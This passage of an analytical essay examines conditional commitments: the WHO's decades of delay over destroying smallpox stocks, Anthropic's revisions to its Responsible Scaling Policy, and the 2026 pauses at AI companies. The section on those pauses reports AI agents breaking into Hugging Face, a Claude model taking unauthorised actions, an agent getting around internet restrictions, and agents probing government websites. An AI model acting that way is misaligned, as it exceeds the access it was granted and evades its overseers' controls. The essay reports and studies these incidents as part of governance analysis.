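She could instead rule that a new limit never applies to a bill she has already received. This stops her from rescuing the car at the last moment but still lets her allow for higher prices next time. But she might hear a worrying noise on Monday and raise the limit before the mechanic looks at the car on Tuesday. The rule works better with a notice period, because she would then have to change the limit before she heard the noise.

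Publishing the reasons for a change takes little effort and doesn't delay an urgent repair. It can't prevent a bad change, but it lets other people compare this year's reasons with last year's and notice if the holder gives a new excuse each time.

An outside judge may still judge badly. If the holder chooses and pays the judge, the judge may favor the holder in order to be hired again. A judge who is blamed for accidents but not for delays may never approve anything. The judge may also know less than the holder and depend on her for evidence.

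### The last stocks of smallpox

The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) make decisions, has been postponing the same irreversible act for about thirty years.

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977. A year later the disease killed Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, who worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still officially hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia.

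In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended that Russia and the United States destroy their stocks of smallpox virus on 30 June 1999, subject to a further decision by the assembly. In May 1999, five weeks or so before that date, it allowed them to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest so that scientists could develop antiviral drugs and better vaccines and study how the virus causes disease. In 2002 the assembly dropped the deadline and said it would propose a new date when the research had produced enough for members to agree on one.

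In 2011 the United States and Russia asked for another five years, and after a long argument the assembly agreed to return to the question in 2014. It could not agree on a date then either, and in 2026 the two laboratories still had their stocks.

A WHO advisory committee reviews each proposed experiment with the live virus and reports on what research is still essential. For the review before the 2011 assembly, WHO also appointed a separate group of outside experts. The assembly, not these groups, decides when to destroy the virus. It usually does so by consensus, and it can only make recommendations to the two countries that hold the stocks. Since 2002, the condition has in effect required the agreement of the states it is supposed to bind.

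Researchers learned a good deal during the delay. American regulators approved a safer vaccine in 2019 and two antiviral drugs that work in different ways, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. The assembly had asked for these kinds of products in 1999, so one could argue that the laboratories no longer need the virus. But two trials in 2024 found that tecovirimat did not speed recovery from mpox, a related disease. That is a reason to doubt how well it would work against smallpox, and a fair argument for keeping the virus.

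Other discoveries changed what destroying the stocks would achieve. In 2014 a worker clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by post. Even if the two official stocks were destroyed, then, someone might still have the virus or be able to make it. The horsepox work also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because destroying them would be less final if scientists could rebuild the virus in an emergency.

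One test of whether a delay reflects learning or evasion is whether people named a finding that would end it, and accepted that finding when it came. The 1999 postponement did fairly well because it had a list of research aims and a final date. The 2002 decision did worse because it let the delay last until everyone agreed to end it, without naming a finding that would settle the matter. The later delays may still have been right, but a member state that wants to keep the virus no longer has to say what would change its position.

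Each delay also looks better on its own than the whole series does, because the risk of an escape adds up over the years. Destruction is hard to undo, so waiting another year seems the safer choice each time. If the chance of an escape were one in 5,000 each year (an invented figure), the risk over thirty years would be about 0.6 per cent. The assembly should compare that risk with the benefits of thirty years of research, not only with those of the next experiment.

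### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) says the policy was based on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined the first sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

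Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, trace its history in the blog post *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic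 would also press the US government to act.

The first clause covered something that might never happen, while the second covered ordinary competition, since a rival was quite likely to reach a threshold with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the policy's commitments were conditional in principle, although many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

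Anthropic also changed several conditions shortly before or after they caused it difficulty.

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | tests due every six months instead of three | the latest tests had been three days late |
| May 2025 | security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | the standard first applied that month |
| February 2026 | a harder AI research threshold replaces an easier one | the company was finding the easier one difficult to rule out |
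| July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | the company's progress was close to the threshold |

Anthropic published a reason for each change. It said, for instance, that the three-month interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and a three-day delay did little harm. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks this standard was meant to reduce. But in each case Anthropic was rewriting a condition it had to meet, when the old wording was inconvenient. A reader who accepts each reason may still find the pattern worrying.

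### What version 3.0 removed and added

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards. Stronger ones, including security good enough to stop most attempts by foreign states to steal a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The new version also drops the general promise to pause.

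Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safer than Anthropic.

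Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if other companies did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. The two rules might lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what every company was doing, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, it would keep the safeguards it started with.

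Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding public goals, and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. The reports describe how dangerous the company's models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. They also cover some unreleased models that the company uses internally.

The Roadmap has a better record of changes than most plans do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists each goal's old wording, target date and outcome. For example, the company aimed by January 2027 to match the people it pays to find ways around its safeguards, and reported that it had done so in October 2026. The record makes it harder to lower a goal quietly, but Anthropic still judges for itself whether it has met its goals.

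### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' reply

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, had helped popularise if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, so his change of approach deserves some weight.

His main reason was that if one careful company stops while the others go on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. As with the government's less careful neighbour, this justifies going ahead only if doing so improves what the others do.

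He also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards and that sufficient regulation was unlikely. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The old policy could therefore have led to a pause that Anthropic was unable to end by itself.

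His remaining argument was about who judges the condition. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence was unclear enough to let it avoid declaring this. In what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity", its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

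The argument is sound but limited. Suppose a pause would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, but the company that has to pay for it admits to only one threshold crossing in five. The pause condition then prevents 20 per cent of the harm. Suppose a milder response would prevent half the harm, and the company admits to four crossings in five because the response costs it little. The milder condition is better because it prevents 40 per cent of the harm.

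But if an outside judge declared four crossings in five, the condition with a pause would prevent 80 per cent. The incentive to deny a crossing is therefore at least as good a reason to change the judge as to drop the pause. Version 3.0 moves only slightly towards outside judgement, since it requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

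Some critics were much harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that people had relied on. He gives it credit for saying so before it had to break them. But he thinks the company has made future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between other companies and governments. In a second essay, he adds that Anthropic can change the new policy whenever it likes, so readers should treat it as a plan and decide how far they trust the people behind it.

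His objection also applies to the old policy, which the company's board could amend too, as the earlier changes show. The old promise constrained Anthropic because giving it up meant doing so in public and losing some trust. But a company can choose to accept that loss, and Anthropic did in February 2026.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and really paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The escape clause would also have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other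 companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

Their comparison leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have announced in February that the pause condition would lapse in a year unless other companies adopted something similar. People who had relied on the promise would then have had time to respond. The policy's rules did not require this notice. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but no earlier. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to keep the company to its public mission.

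### A threshold crossed

Anthropic has changed the policy four times since February. A change in April allowed pauses that the policy does not require, and another gave the Trust power to approve outside reviewers. The most important changes concern the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The old policy had an early threshold, a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming hard to say with confidence and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a more distant one, a model that could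 fit two years of AI progress into one.

Version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, narrows the threshold again. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other difficulties halved it, progress would continue at the old rate. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold, because it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. It admits that the idea has been difficult to turn into a measurement.

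An outside evaluator, the non-profit METR, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to private data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

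METR depended on Anthropic for the data, and Anthropic could remove anything confidential from what it published, but METR could disclose any removal and whether it affected the findings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, even though Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, close to the limit of 2. With this much uncertainty, two honest judges could easily disagree.

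Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Zinner, whose newsletter quotes the filing, says the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research that produces an acceleration is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders can't check the forecast, and the filing does not identify the models involved.

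The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour does it less harm. It is weak evidence for that prediction, though, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and could have faced legal trouble for misleading investors. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. Under the older versions, a comparable finding would have required stronger safeguards or a pause, unless Anthropic used the escape clause.

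### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

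Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions. The models were being tested without their normal safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before going back.

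Anthropic paused at its own discretion, without any condition in its policy requiring it to. Hacking was never one of the policy's formal risk categories, and version 3.0 had removed the remaining references to it five months before the pause. Discretion worked better than the written conditions in this case because the people in charge could respond to a danger the conditions did not cover.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its Preparedness Framework, similar in purpose to Anthropic's policy, already called for the company to halt development at the highest level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach that level, and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. A prior condition probably played some part in that decision, but the two-week training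 pause looks more like a response to the break-in.

In September OpenAI announced a further pause covering its most capable models. News agencies differed on the cause. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If OpenAI had named a condition for pausing beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it had been met.

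These pauses are evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes stop without a rule forcing it to. They are less reassuring about catastrophes. Each company stopped after something had gone wrong, and the harm was small enough to leave time for a response. The companies also paused only some of their work and decided for themselves when to resume. Anthropic's criteria for sending teams back were a sensible precaution, but it wrote them after the incidents, when it already knew what to fix.

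That autumn, Anthropic tried to act before an incident occurred. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress. At the end of November, he said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to at least January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

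The 14-day rule is a real prior condition, since an observable event starts a fixed waiting period, but the period is very short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. The waiting periods would then add only 84 days in total. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

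Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to find this out, or to stop if it did. Amodei could answer part of the complaint by naming a result that would change his mind and letting someone outside the company look for it.
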